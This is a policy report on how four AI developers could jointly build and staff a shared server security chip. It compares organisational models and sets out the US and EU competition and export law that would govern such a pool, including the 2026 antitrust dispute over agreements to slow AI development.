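| Open-source project under a foundation | Each member employs its own | Members pay their own staff, plus dues for administration | A board of sponsors, and the engineers who review changes | Contributors, who license the work to everyone | It stops contributing and paying dues |
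| Non-profit with its own engineers | The non-profit | Members, perhaps with grants | A board of members, with a director running the work | The non-profit, which licenses it to members or to everyone | It gives notice and keeps its licence |
| Membership research centre | The centre, alongside visiting engineers | Partners in each programme, with some public money | The centre, after consulting the partners | Mostly the centre, with licences for partners | It lets its programme contract run out |
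| Jointly owned company | The company | Shareholders at first, then customers | Directors whom the shareholders appoint | The company | It sells its shares, usually to the other owners |
| Government-run programme | An agency and its contractors | Taxpayers | Officials | The state or the contractors, depending on the contract | It stops taking part, though the government can also end the programme |

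A would probably choose the foundation, because influence in an open-source project goes to whoever writes and reviews the code, and A is the only one of the four with many chip engineers to send. A would also spend little cash. Such a project is easy to start. The *Open Project Rules* (2021) of OASIS Open, a non-profit that hosts open standards and software, allow a single sponsor to begin one if its dues reach a minimum, it names a contributor and it submits a charter. But nobody in the project can assign dull work, such as testing how the debug port behaves during a reset, so that work goes undone if no member's engineers want to do it. D could read all the code but would have no one to change it.

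D has some money but no specialists, so it would prefer a non-profit with its own engineers. lowRISC, the British non-profit that hosts OpenTitan, works roughly like this. A director can assign engineers to the dull tests, and the same engineers can help D fit the chip to its boards. A is likely to object that its fees pay for help that only D needs, so the non-profit may have to charge separately for that help.

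The best-known membership research centre is imec, in Leuven, Belgium. Competing chip makers pay to join the same research programme, send engineers to work beside imec's own, and receive a non-exclusive licence to the shared results. Imec began in 1984 with money from the Flemish government and now earns most of its income from companies. B might like this form best. Because B rents its computing power, the chip is useless to it unless its cloud company installs one, and a neutral centre could admit that company as another partner. B could also leave when its contract ended, which would suit it because it may change cloud providers. However, the centre would have its own research plans, and four developers who want one small chip would not be its most important customers.

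C installs servers in its own data centres and wants parts with a warranty and a support line. A jointly owned company would suit it, and could recover some of the cost by selling chips to outsiders. But a company that depends on chip sales has a reason to keep quiet about flaws in its chips. Leaving the company is also slow, because the owners have to agree on what the shares are worth.

A government-run programme would cost the developers least, so D might favour that as well. IFP suggests two versions. One follows DARPA, the American defence research agency, and funds separate teams to try competing approaches. The other is a focused research organisation, a temporary non-profit with one technical goal, which forgoes parallel attempts to move faster. IFP argues that industry will not build the technology alone, because no company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives,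 and companies underinvest in public goods such as safety.

This argument is weak for the four developers' first chip, since each of them wants one for its own servers. It is much stronger for later functions, such as proving to a rival state how large a training run was, because most of their benefit goes to other people. Other governments may also trust a chip from a government programme less than one from any other source.

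The non-profit looks like the best fit for this chip. It gives all four developers access to the same specialists without depending on chip sales or on a ministry's budget. If it publishes the design under an open licence, A also gets much of what it wanted from the foundation.

### Ownership and leaving

An open licence removes much of the argument over ownership, because everyone can go on using the design, including a member that leaves. Patents need more care, because if A contributed a glitch detector that it had patented, it could later leave and demand royalties from the other three. Each member should therefore grant a permanent patent licence for whatever it contributes. Under OASIS Open's *OASIS Membership Agreement*, a sponsor can vote on a project's governing board only if it has signed a licence agreement covering its contributions, though a sponsor that declines still gets recognition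 for its funding.

Leaving also creates more work for the members that stay. If one of four developers leaves halfway through two years of common work, with 30 engineer-years still to do, the other three must each contribute 10 engineer-years instead of 7.5. With a twelve-month notice period, the departing member still owes its 7.5 engineer-years, or $3 million at the rate above, so the others' shares don't change. A much longer period would mainly discourage companies from joining.

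A member that leaves the organisation will probably keep using the chip for years, so it should continue to receive attack findings and report its own for as long as the chip is in its servers. Otherwise, attackers can practise on its unrepaired machines and then use the same method on everyone else's.

Four members with one vote each can tie. An independent chair could break ties on technical questions, while changing the licence or admitting a new member could require unanimity. The founding agreement can set a deadline for disclosing flaws, and members should not vote on whether to disclose them.

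### Natcast and the withdrawal of public money

A publicly funded pool can lose its staff quickly, as the US National Semiconductor Technology Center did. Congress provided for the centre in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 so that companies and universities could share research facilities and design tools and train workers. The Commerce Department chose Natcast, a new non-profit, to run it, with sites planned in New York, California and Arizona. In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the department and Natcast signed a long-term funding agreement.

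In August 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, declared the agreement unlawful, arguing that officials had lacked the authority to set up Natcast. His department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion, and Natcast laid off most of its staff.

The pool's main purpose is to bring specialists together, and reassembling them once they have found other jobs is much harder than transferring a building or a software licence to another operator. Companies that had planned to use the centre could do little, because the government was paying for nearly all of it. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, were already paying about half the cost when their public funding ended, and they carried on.

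Natcast is only one case, and its budget was hundreds of times larger than the pool's. A programme costing $30 million might attract less political attention, though it would have fewer defenders. The four developers could still protect themselves cheaply. Their fees should cover the core engineers, and public grants should pay for things that can stop without wrecking the project, such as training places and laboratory equipment. With 16 core engineers, a reserve of six months' costs would be $3.2 million. The non-profit should check that any agency offering a grant has clear legal authority to make it.

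### Alliances that AI developers already have

The developers might not need to found a new organisation if an existing alliance could do the job. The Coalition for Secure AI has perhaps the most suitable members. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the founders, along with the chip makers Intel and Nvidia. OASIS Open hosts the coalition, which had more than 40 partner organisations by February 2026, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). The technology news site MeriTalk reported that the coalition's scope at launch included model theft, which the security chip is partly meant to prevent. But the coalition's four listed workstreams cover software supply chains, preparation for new kinds of cyberattack, risk governance and secure design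 for AI agents.

The coalition's funding would not pay for a chip either. Coalition for Secure AI's *Join Us* lists top dues of $70,000 a year, which mainly pay for administration, events and similar services. If 40 partners each paid that, dues would total $2.8 million a year, enough for seven engineers at the illustrative rate. As in any foundation project, volunteers and staff paid by the members do most of the technical work.

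The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its *Our mission* describes a non-profit funded by members' fees, with an operating board of their representatives. According to its *AI Security Workstream*, its security work consists of workshops and advice on good practice. The title closest to this report's subject in the Forum's *Publications*, which runs to July 2026, is a 2024 brief on measuring training compute.

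The Frontier Model Forum has experience sharing information about vulnerabilities and threats, which is among the hardest assets to share. According to its *Progress Update*, members exchange this information in confidence under an agreement that protects their intellectual property. This is the Forum's own assessment, but it suggests that rival developers will tell each other about security flaws once they have agreed legal terms.

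The newest of these groups is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* lists the 37 founders, which include Microsoft and the EDA companies Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three are also missing from the much longer list in an October copy of Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which includes Intel and Amazon. Infosecurity Magazine could not establish why they were absent, but its article *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, who thinks the major frontier developers need to take part.

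This alliance could plausibly take an interest in hardware, since its founders include three EDA companies and a leading chip designer. So far it has concentrated on software and AI agents. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists contributed tools such as vulnerability scanners and access controls. Under the proposed guidelines, companies would report AI incidents and near misses confidentially.

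None of the three alliances lists a chip-verification programme. Members might be running one privately, but they would have little reason to hide a programme meant to convince outsiders. The coalition could still host the chip's specification, and the Forum's agreement could be a model for exchanging attack findings. In either case, the four developers would need a separate budget and their own engineers.

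### Chip makers as members

The pool would benefit greatly from having chip makers as members. They employ many of the people it needs, and only they can explain exactly how their accelerators start up. They also have a reason to join, because supporting one common security chip is cheaper than meeting a different demand from every large customer. Nvidia and AMD helped start Caliptra. But membership has risks for them, because outside checkers may find embarrassing flaws in their products, and a chip that reports on its owner could put off buyers.

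Nvidia has publicly opposed the most intrusive kind of control, a circuit that can disable a chip remotely. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its August 2025 post, argues that such a circuit is a single point of failure. An attacker who learned to trigger it could shut down hospitals and data centres, and the owner could not remove it. Nvidia's example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the built-in government access undermined users' trust. Nvidia accepts optional software that the customer controls, and says security should come from layered defences, thorough testing and independent validation.

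This is a good objection to kill switches, but most current proposals would require less. The Chip Security Act is an American bill meant to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to China. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee website allows the security mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a location check can use a feature that modern GPUs already have for proving their identity, and reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the bill would let the authorities learn where chips are but not switch them off. Outside researchers found the Clipper chip's flaws, which is a reason to let outside researchers examine a design before anyone manufactures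 it.

This reply does not work for every proposal. The version of the guarantee processor that blocks an AI chip until its owner installs an update comes close to what Nvidia fears. So does a plan by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, to require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connects. The four developers should decide early whether their chip will only report or will also enforce rules, because chip makers would have much less reason to stay out of a pool whose chip only reports.

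Nvidia and its industry association have also questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. On 30 November, shortly before its chief executive was due to face questions in Congress about chips reaching China, the company announced that specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This makes it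 hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it is little evidence of how well the software would work if a chip's owner tried to falsify the data.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 it was close to passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of its sponsor, Bill Huizenga. By November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), which both chambers still had to pass.

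The Chip Security Act would give chip makers a reason to care about verifying where chips are, but perhaps not to join the pool, because they might be able to comply with software and inspections alone. It would also add few people to check chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department's export bureau would need the equivalent of ten more employees for work such as writing regulations and processing licences, with none to take chips apart.

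If chip makers join, they should be able to send engineers, propose changes to the specification and see any finding that affects their products. They should not choose the evaluators or decide what the evaluators publish. Two competing chip makers would be safer than one, because neither could then shape the design around its own boards. Signs of trouble would include a specification that gradually fills with details only one vendor's servers need, or a vendor whose engineers attend every meeting for six months without contributing a test.

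### Staffing the pool

The common work and a second review come to 80 engineer-years, which means an average of 40 people over two years. The non-profit might divide the work like this:

| Source of staff | Engineer-years | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent core team of 16 | 32 | Architecture, RTL, verification and coordination |
| Ten secondees at any one time | 20 | Verification, and fitting the chip to members' boards |
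| Specialist contractors | 8 | Physical design and other short tasks |
| A separate independent firm | 20 | The second review |

The core team matters most after the chip ships. If a researcher reports an attack three years later, someone has to remember why the debug port waits before it reads the mode register. By then the secondees, whom the members lend and continue to employ, will have returned to the members. Secondees bring knowledge that the core team lacks, such as how a member's servers behave during a power failure. They probably need to stay for at least a year, since they will spend the first few months learning the design.

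Contracts suit work that needs rare skills for a short time. The independent firm should disclose any work it does for the members or their suppliers. Its contract should let the pool share the full report with every member. The firm should report to the board, because if it reports to the core team's manager, it may soften its findings to win the next contract.

Training places are the only item here that adds specialists instead of reallocating existing ones. A trainee might spend 18 months working beside an experienced formal verification engineer or evaluator. If supervising each trainee takes a fifth of a senior specialist's time, six trainees take up the time of 1.2 senior specialists. That is a heavy load in the first year but probably worthwhile by the third, if the trainees stay in security. If most of them leave for better-paid accelerator teams, the pool is paying to train its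 members' product staff.

Secondment gives members a financial incentive to send junior people. Suppose the pool credits each lent engineer-year at $400,000 against a member's fees. A senior specialist costs the member $600,000 a year and a new graduate $250,000, so the member loses $200,000 by lending the specialist and gains $150,000 by lending the graduate. Signs of this problem are a steadily more junior intake and core engineers spending more of their time redoing secondees' work. The core team should interview candidates, set the credit according to their skill, and have the right to send people back.

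Secondees may also return with knowledge of rivals' products. An engineer from B who has spent a year fitting the chip to C's boards will know how many accelerators each board holds. Only core staff should therefore work on a member's private annex, and a returning secondee should spend several months away from competing products. Access logs can show whether someone has opened files unrelated to their task. People who suspect a leak put less in writing, so a less obvious sign is that members' documents become vaguer and their engineers start answering questions only by telephone.

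The pool can also take specialists from the teams it was meant to help. If A has five security specialists, and the core team recruits two and borrows a third, A has two left to protect its own accelerators and fit the shared chip to them. The members can detect this by counting the specialists across all four companies and the pool once a year. If the total is flat while the members' security posts stay empty for longer, the pool has only moved people. Fixed secondment terms, a guaranteed job to return to and more training places would help. The members cannot simply promise not to hire each other's engineers, because that may break competition law.

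## Staying within competition and export law

The four developers could end up in court if they promise not to hire each other's engineers, even if everything else the pool does is lawful. Judges examine each agreement between competitors separately, so the project's good purpose will not excuse an unlawful clause.

The main US competition statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its wording bans every agreement in restraint of trade, but the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. Courts use two tests, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Price fixing, dividing up a market and restricting output are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without examining their effects. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Anyone who wins damages normally collects three times the loss, so companies take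 even doubtful claims seriously.

### Three kinds of agreement

Designing a security chip together is joint research. The developers combine people and money to create something that D, at least, could not have built alone, and each stays free to sell what it likes. Courts judge this under the rule of reason. A research pool can still harm competition if its members are the only companies able to develop a product and they stop competing to improve it. That risk is small here because none of the four sells security chips.

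Exchanging vulnerability information creates no common product, but courts generally apply the rule of reason to it too, looking mainly at what the information is about. If A learns that a voltage drop opens the debug port, it can repair its own servers. It learns nothing about C's prices, and both companies have as much reason to compete as before.

Agreements on pace or output, such as promises to train smaller models, release them later or use less computing power, are much riskier. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such a promise as an output restriction, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to make it lawful. The closest precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from competing on price, and the society argued that low bids led to poor work and endangered the public. The Supreme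 Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable, and only Congress can exempt an industry for that reason.

Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A chip pool is joint investment of this kind, as long as the members really do keep control of their own timetables. The developers' activities would fall out roughly like this:

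| What the four developers do | Kind of agreement | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification, RTL and tests, and pay for a second review | Joint research | A promise never to develop or buy another security chip |
| Order a common production run of the chip | Joint research and production | Adding the members' accelerators to the order |
| Tell each other how to open the debug port with a voltage drop | Vulnerability exchange | Adding launch dates or customers' names |
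| Agree that nobody will release a new model until the chip is in every server | Pace or output | Each company deciding this alone, or a government requiring it |
| Agree to cap training runs and use the chip to prove compliance | Pace or output | A government setting the cap |

The last row matters for later versions of the chip, which might perform some functions of a guarantee processor. Building a device that can prove the size of a training run is research, but promising a rival to stay below a certain size is an agreement on output, whatever device checks it. The charter should therefore say that the pool develops ways to measure training runs and leaves any limits on their size to governments or to each company.

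### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed a law to protect joint research in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. The law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, defines a joint venture broadly, covering work such as developing and testing engineering techniques, building prototypes, producing a product, and collecting and exchanging research information. The four developers' non-profit would probably qualify as one.

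The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, considering its effects on competition in research as well as in products. This protection applies automatically, but members must notify the government to limit their liability to actual damages instead of treble damages.

One member can file the notification for all of them. It must notify both the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of the signing of the written agreement, so an agreement signed on 1 March has a deadline of 30 May. The notification must identify the members and describe the venture's nature and objectives. The government then publishes a short notice, but it does not approve or reject the project. When a member joins or leaves, the others have 90 days to report the change.

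Suppose a court found that the pool had unlawfully cost a small competitor $5 million. The members would owe $15 million without notification, or $5 million plus interest with it, and the competitor's legal costs in either case. The limit covers only conduct within the scope of the notification, so a vague or outdated description could leave the members owing the full $15 million. The Act also lets a defendant recover its legal costs if the claim against it was frivolous.

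Several activities fall outside the Act's definition of a joint venture:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, prices or marketing that the venture does not reasonably need, such as how many servers C expects to rent to hospitals;
- agreeing how members will market their own products, or dividing customers between them;
- restricting what members produce outside the venture;
- restricting members' other research, except where this is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of confidential information or of the venture's results.

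The Act does not protect these activities, though they are not automatically illegal. Holland & Knight thinks the Act only partly protects agreements on the pace of AI development, probably mainly because its protection excludes limits on members' own production.

The Act protects joint production only if the main production facilities are in the United States. The companies that control the members must also be American or come from countries whose competition law treats American companies no less favourably than domestic ones. If the four developers use a foundry in Taiwan, they may lose protection for the production run, although it is unclear whether an ordinary foundry order counts as production by the venture. The design work and prototypes would stay protected, because the Act counts them as research. The members should get legal advice before choosing a foundry.

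### Where US guidance stands

From 2000 until 2024, companies could also consult joint guidelines from the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026) explains that the guidelines covered joint ventures, research agreements and information exchange, and described "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were no longer reliable for modern markets.

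On 23 February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into what should replace them, with comments due by 24 April. In the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announcement, chairman Andrew Ferguson blamed the previous administration for leaving "millions of businesses in the dark". *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, points out that companies lost a safety zone for research ventures as well as the general one, which covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. They also lost a zone for information exchange, which the agencies had written for health care but other industries had come to rely on. The International Center for Law & Economics wants the agencies to bring back the general zone.

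The agencies had probably not issued replacement guidance by November. They had issued no draft when Wiley wrote, three days after the inquiry opened. The Justice Department was reportedly still considering new guidance in September, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in November.

This matters less for the chip than it might seem, because the guidelines never bound the courts and the underlying law has not changed. The 20% zone would also have been hard to apply, because it is unclear which market to measure. The four developers have no share of the market for security chips, but they might have well over 20% of the market for frontier AI models.

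The same two agencies issued a policy statement in 2014 on sharing cybersecurity information, which is relevant to vulnerability exchange. According to an article on the legal website Mondaq, the agencies considered properly designed sharing of technical threat information unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers information such as attack signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans. A description of how to glitch the security chip fits well within the technical category. The article adds that the statement does not necessarily settle questions about release timing or the pace of development.

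The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange threat indicators for cybersecurity purposes. But Congress let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only for a short period. The pool should check that the act is in force before relying on it, and design the exchange to be lawful without it.

The developers can also ask the Antitrust Division about their own project. Under the business review procedure, a company describes a plan, and the Division states in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the Division relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026. On 5 August, the Division withdrew a letter it had sent in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises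 investors on how to vote.

The withdrawal shows that these letters are not permanent, though one that lasted 39 years would far outlast a security chip. More seriously, a letter does not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. According to the Mondaq article, courts may find agency guidance persuasive, but it applies only to what the agencies themselves will do. A request still looks worthwhile for this project, because the plan is narrow enough to describe fully and the lawyers' fees would be small compared with a budget of $32 million. The developers should ask before lending any staff, since a plan is much easier to change than a working organisation.

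### The dispute over a waiver for AI safety talks

In autumn 2026, AI developers and competition officials argued in public about whether cooperation on safety needs special permission. The argument began on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow frontier development until safety research could catch up. He suggested that companies could agree on checkpoints, requiring a model with a particular dangerous capability to pass certain safety tests before further development, and could also limit the computing power used in training. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult, and asked the government to mediate or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

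OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the general aim but said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The Indian Express reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

Ferguson, speaking for himself rather than the FTC, said that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for protection from new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Smaller rivals had the same worry. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology under an antitrust waiver.

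According to the Mondaq article, two former enforcers thought existing law was enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said that AI has no exemption from existing laws and that those laws can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under the previous administration, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the Division's current head, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and pointed to the 2014 statement on cybersecurity.

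Part of the disagreement arises because "safety" covers different activities. OpenAI and Kanter seem to be right about exchanging information on threats, since companies already do it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Frontier Model Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. Amodei has a much better case on agreed limits to development, because the *Professional Engineers* decision leaves little room for a safety defence. Ferguson and Gomez raise a policy objection, that established developers who could lawfully agree to slow down might also use the agreement to protect their lead.

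A government waiver might not achieve what Amodei wants. According to the Mondaq article, an agency cannot create a new statutory exemption. It can promise not to sue, but customers and competitors could still sue unless Congress changed the law. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also found little support for one among a panel of antitrust experts. Most of the panel preferred guidance, including prompt replies to requests for business review letters. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

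On 18 September, before the officials had decided, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint dates most of the coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs say slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable.

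The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for an exemption. They object only to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, which they call a "shortcut". The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not settle whether the companies made an agreement.

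It is hard to predict how a court will treat public expressions of agreement, but a recent case against 32 American private colleges offers some guidance. Students allege that the colleges agreed not to compete for applicants whom one of them had admitted early. National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed* explains that the judge treated a joint statement by some of the colleges as direct evidence of an agreement and let the case continue. But those colleges had promised to honour commitments that students made to other colleges. A social media post welcoming a rival's essay is much less specific, so the AI plaintiffs may find it harder to prove an agreement this way.

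This dispute has little direct bearing on the chip, because the plaintiffs' theory depends on slower progress and a shared security chip does not slow anyone's models. The chip may allow D to offer a service it could not otherwise afford. The larger risk is indirect. If the four developers were also defendants in a case like this, the plaintiffs could demand the pool's minutes and might describe the chip as a way to police the slowdown. The members should therefore keep any discussion of development pace out of the pool, including its social events, and send different executives to any talks about pace.

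### Hazards particular to a chip pool

The best-known no-poach cases involved several companies that employ chip engineers. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to cold-call each other's staff. Some of these companies were working together on products, but their promises covered all employees and weren't tied to a particular project. The companies settled with the government. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action, in which these companies and Lucasfilm paid a total of $435 million.

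A member will not lend its best formal verification engineer if it expects a rival to recruit her. To address this, the pool should rely on confidentiality and on the fixed terms and guaranteed return already in its secondment agreements. If these prove insufficient, the 2010 settlements show what a lawful restriction might look like. They allowed a written promise not to solicit staff if a genuine collaboration reasonably required it and if the promise covered only employees directly involved and had a definite end. The engineer must remain free to apply for any job.

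Salaries raise a similar problem. The pool credits members for the engineers they lend, and if those credits were based on salaries, each member could learn what its rivals pay for scarce skills. The core team should instead set the credits using its own skill bands and keep members' payroll data out of the discussion.

Joint buying is lawful in many circumstances and could save D a lot of money. It becomes a problem when the buyers together have enough power to force a supplier's price down, or when they learn too much about each other's costs. As a rough guide to scale, a now-withdrawn safety zone for health care covered joint purchases that made up less than 35% of a product's sales and less than 20% of each participant's revenue. A $20 security chip on a $300,000 server is far below the second limit and would take up a tiny share of a foundry's capacity.

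The danger is that the joint purchasing expands. Once the non-profit has negotiated a good price for EDA tools, the members may ask it to negotiate licences for their accelerator teams too. Only three large vendors sell these tools, and the four developers might be important customers of all of them. Foundry slots for advanced accelerators are scarcer still, and a joint reservation could leave a smaller developer without any. The pool should therefore buy only what the common chip needs, leave members free to buy elsewhere, and have its own staff do the negotiating.

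The pool's members could also shut out a competitor, such as E, a small developer outside the pool. Suppose hospitals start to require the chip's attestation before they send data to an AI service. The members could then refuse to license the chip to E, make it wait a year, or, more subtly, write a specification that only their own boards can meet.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to stop a safety association from approving plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel group's private standard-setting campaign was not immune from antitrust law.

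An open licence is the best protection for E, because E can then use the design without asking anyone. The pool should also sell finished chips to non-members on the same terms, set lower fees for smaller companies, and publish its membership criteria. Requiring unanimity to admit a new member would give every developer a veto over its competitors, so it would be safer to let the independent chair decide whether an applicant meets the criteria. Applications that stay pending for months, or technical objections that always come from the applicant's closest rival, would be warning signs.

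Project schedules are perhaps the easiest way to leak information by accident. Suppose C orders 40,000 security chips for delivery by March. If each server board carries one security chip and eight accelerators, C's rivals can work out that it is about to add some 320,000 accelerators, and when, even if nobody has discussed strategy.

Publishing only the total order does not help much when there are four members, because each can subtract its own order and find out what the other three ordered together. If two members leave, each remaining member can work out the other's exact order. The withdrawn safety zone for information exchange required data from at least five companies, so four developers could never have met it. It also required that no company contribute more than a quarter of the data and that the data generally be more than three months old.

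The pool can avoid most of this by fixing two production dates a year in advance, so that members have no reason to explain when they need chips. Each member privately tells the neutral staff how many chips it wants from the next run, and the staff don't share totals with members. A competition lawyer should approve meeting agendas and attend when product staff are present. An engineer mentioning a product to justify a requested schedule change is a warning sign.

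Neutral staff are useful only if they keep members' information to themselves. *Airlines accused of sharing pricing data to inflate fares* (Roby) describes a lawsuit alleging that seven American airlines fed data to a common company and in return received a tool for watching each other's fares. A court has yet to decide whether this happened, but the plaintiffs' theory is that an intermediary provides no protection if rivals can get from it the information they would otherwise have exchanged directly. The pool's staff should give members only what they need to do their part of the work, even if a member offers to share its own figures in return.

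### The European exemption for research

The four developers also have to comply with EU law if their agreement affects competition there. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but a 2023 regulation exempts many research and development agreements as a class until the end of June 2035. Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify for this block exemption and do not need to notify anyone.

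If the parties compete, the exemption applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign the agreement. Under the regulation, whether they compete depends on the products and technologies that the joint work could improve or replace. The four developers compete in AI models but sell no security chips, so they may not count as competitors here. In that case, the exemption applies for the duration of the research, whatever their market shares. If they also exploit the results jointly, it continues for seven years after the product first goes on sale in the EU.

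Admitting chip makers could change this, because two competing accelerator vendors might both sell products with security blocks that the common chip could replace. Their market shares would then count, and together they could easily exceed 25%. That would not make the agreement illegal, but the members would have to assess its benefits and harm individually, with less certainty about the result.

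The regulation also requires that all parties have full access to the final results for further research and for use in their products, which an open licence would largely provide. The members may not fix prices or generally limit their output. They also may not stop each other from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work ends. A single restriction of this kind removes the exemption from the whole agreement, so the pool's lawyers should read the entire contract, not just the part about research.

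European courts are strict about exchanges of commercial plans. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's highest court held that a single meeting between competitors could be enough to establish unlawful coordination. A member that accidentally hears another member's launch date should therefore object at once and have its objection recorded in the minutes, because silence can look like acceptance.

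### Export rules and the advantage of publishing

Even when competition law allows developers to share information, export law may limit which engineers can receive it. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A designer in California can make one by showing an unpublished circuit to a foreign colleague at the next desk. The person's country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and the rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

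Whether a release needs an export licence depends on the technology, the country and sometimes the recipient, and the encryption in a security chip brings additional rules. Many releases need no licence, but someone has to check each combination. The pool would have about 40 people on average, from at least four companies plus contractors, and an outside test laboratory might well be in Europe. If the files were confidential, the staff would have to classify each kind of file and control who could open it. The easiest way to reduce that work would be to hire only Americans, but specialists are already scarce and this would leave even fewer to choose from.

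Publishing the design removes most of this burden. Technology and software that anyone can obtain and share freely generally fall outside the regulations. Posting the design on a public website qualifies, but posting it on a members-only portal does not, even if membership is free and includes companies from twenty countries. Anyone who publishes encryption source code that uses non-standard cryptography must also notify the US government by email. This is another reason for a security chip to use standard algorithms, which experts have already studied.

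A design that the pool intends to publish in two years is still unpublished today, although a separate exclusion for fundamental research may cover some of the work if its authors are free to publish. The simplest approach is to develop the chip in a public repository from the first week, so that engineers of any nationality, and outside reviewers unknown to the pool, can all work on the same files.

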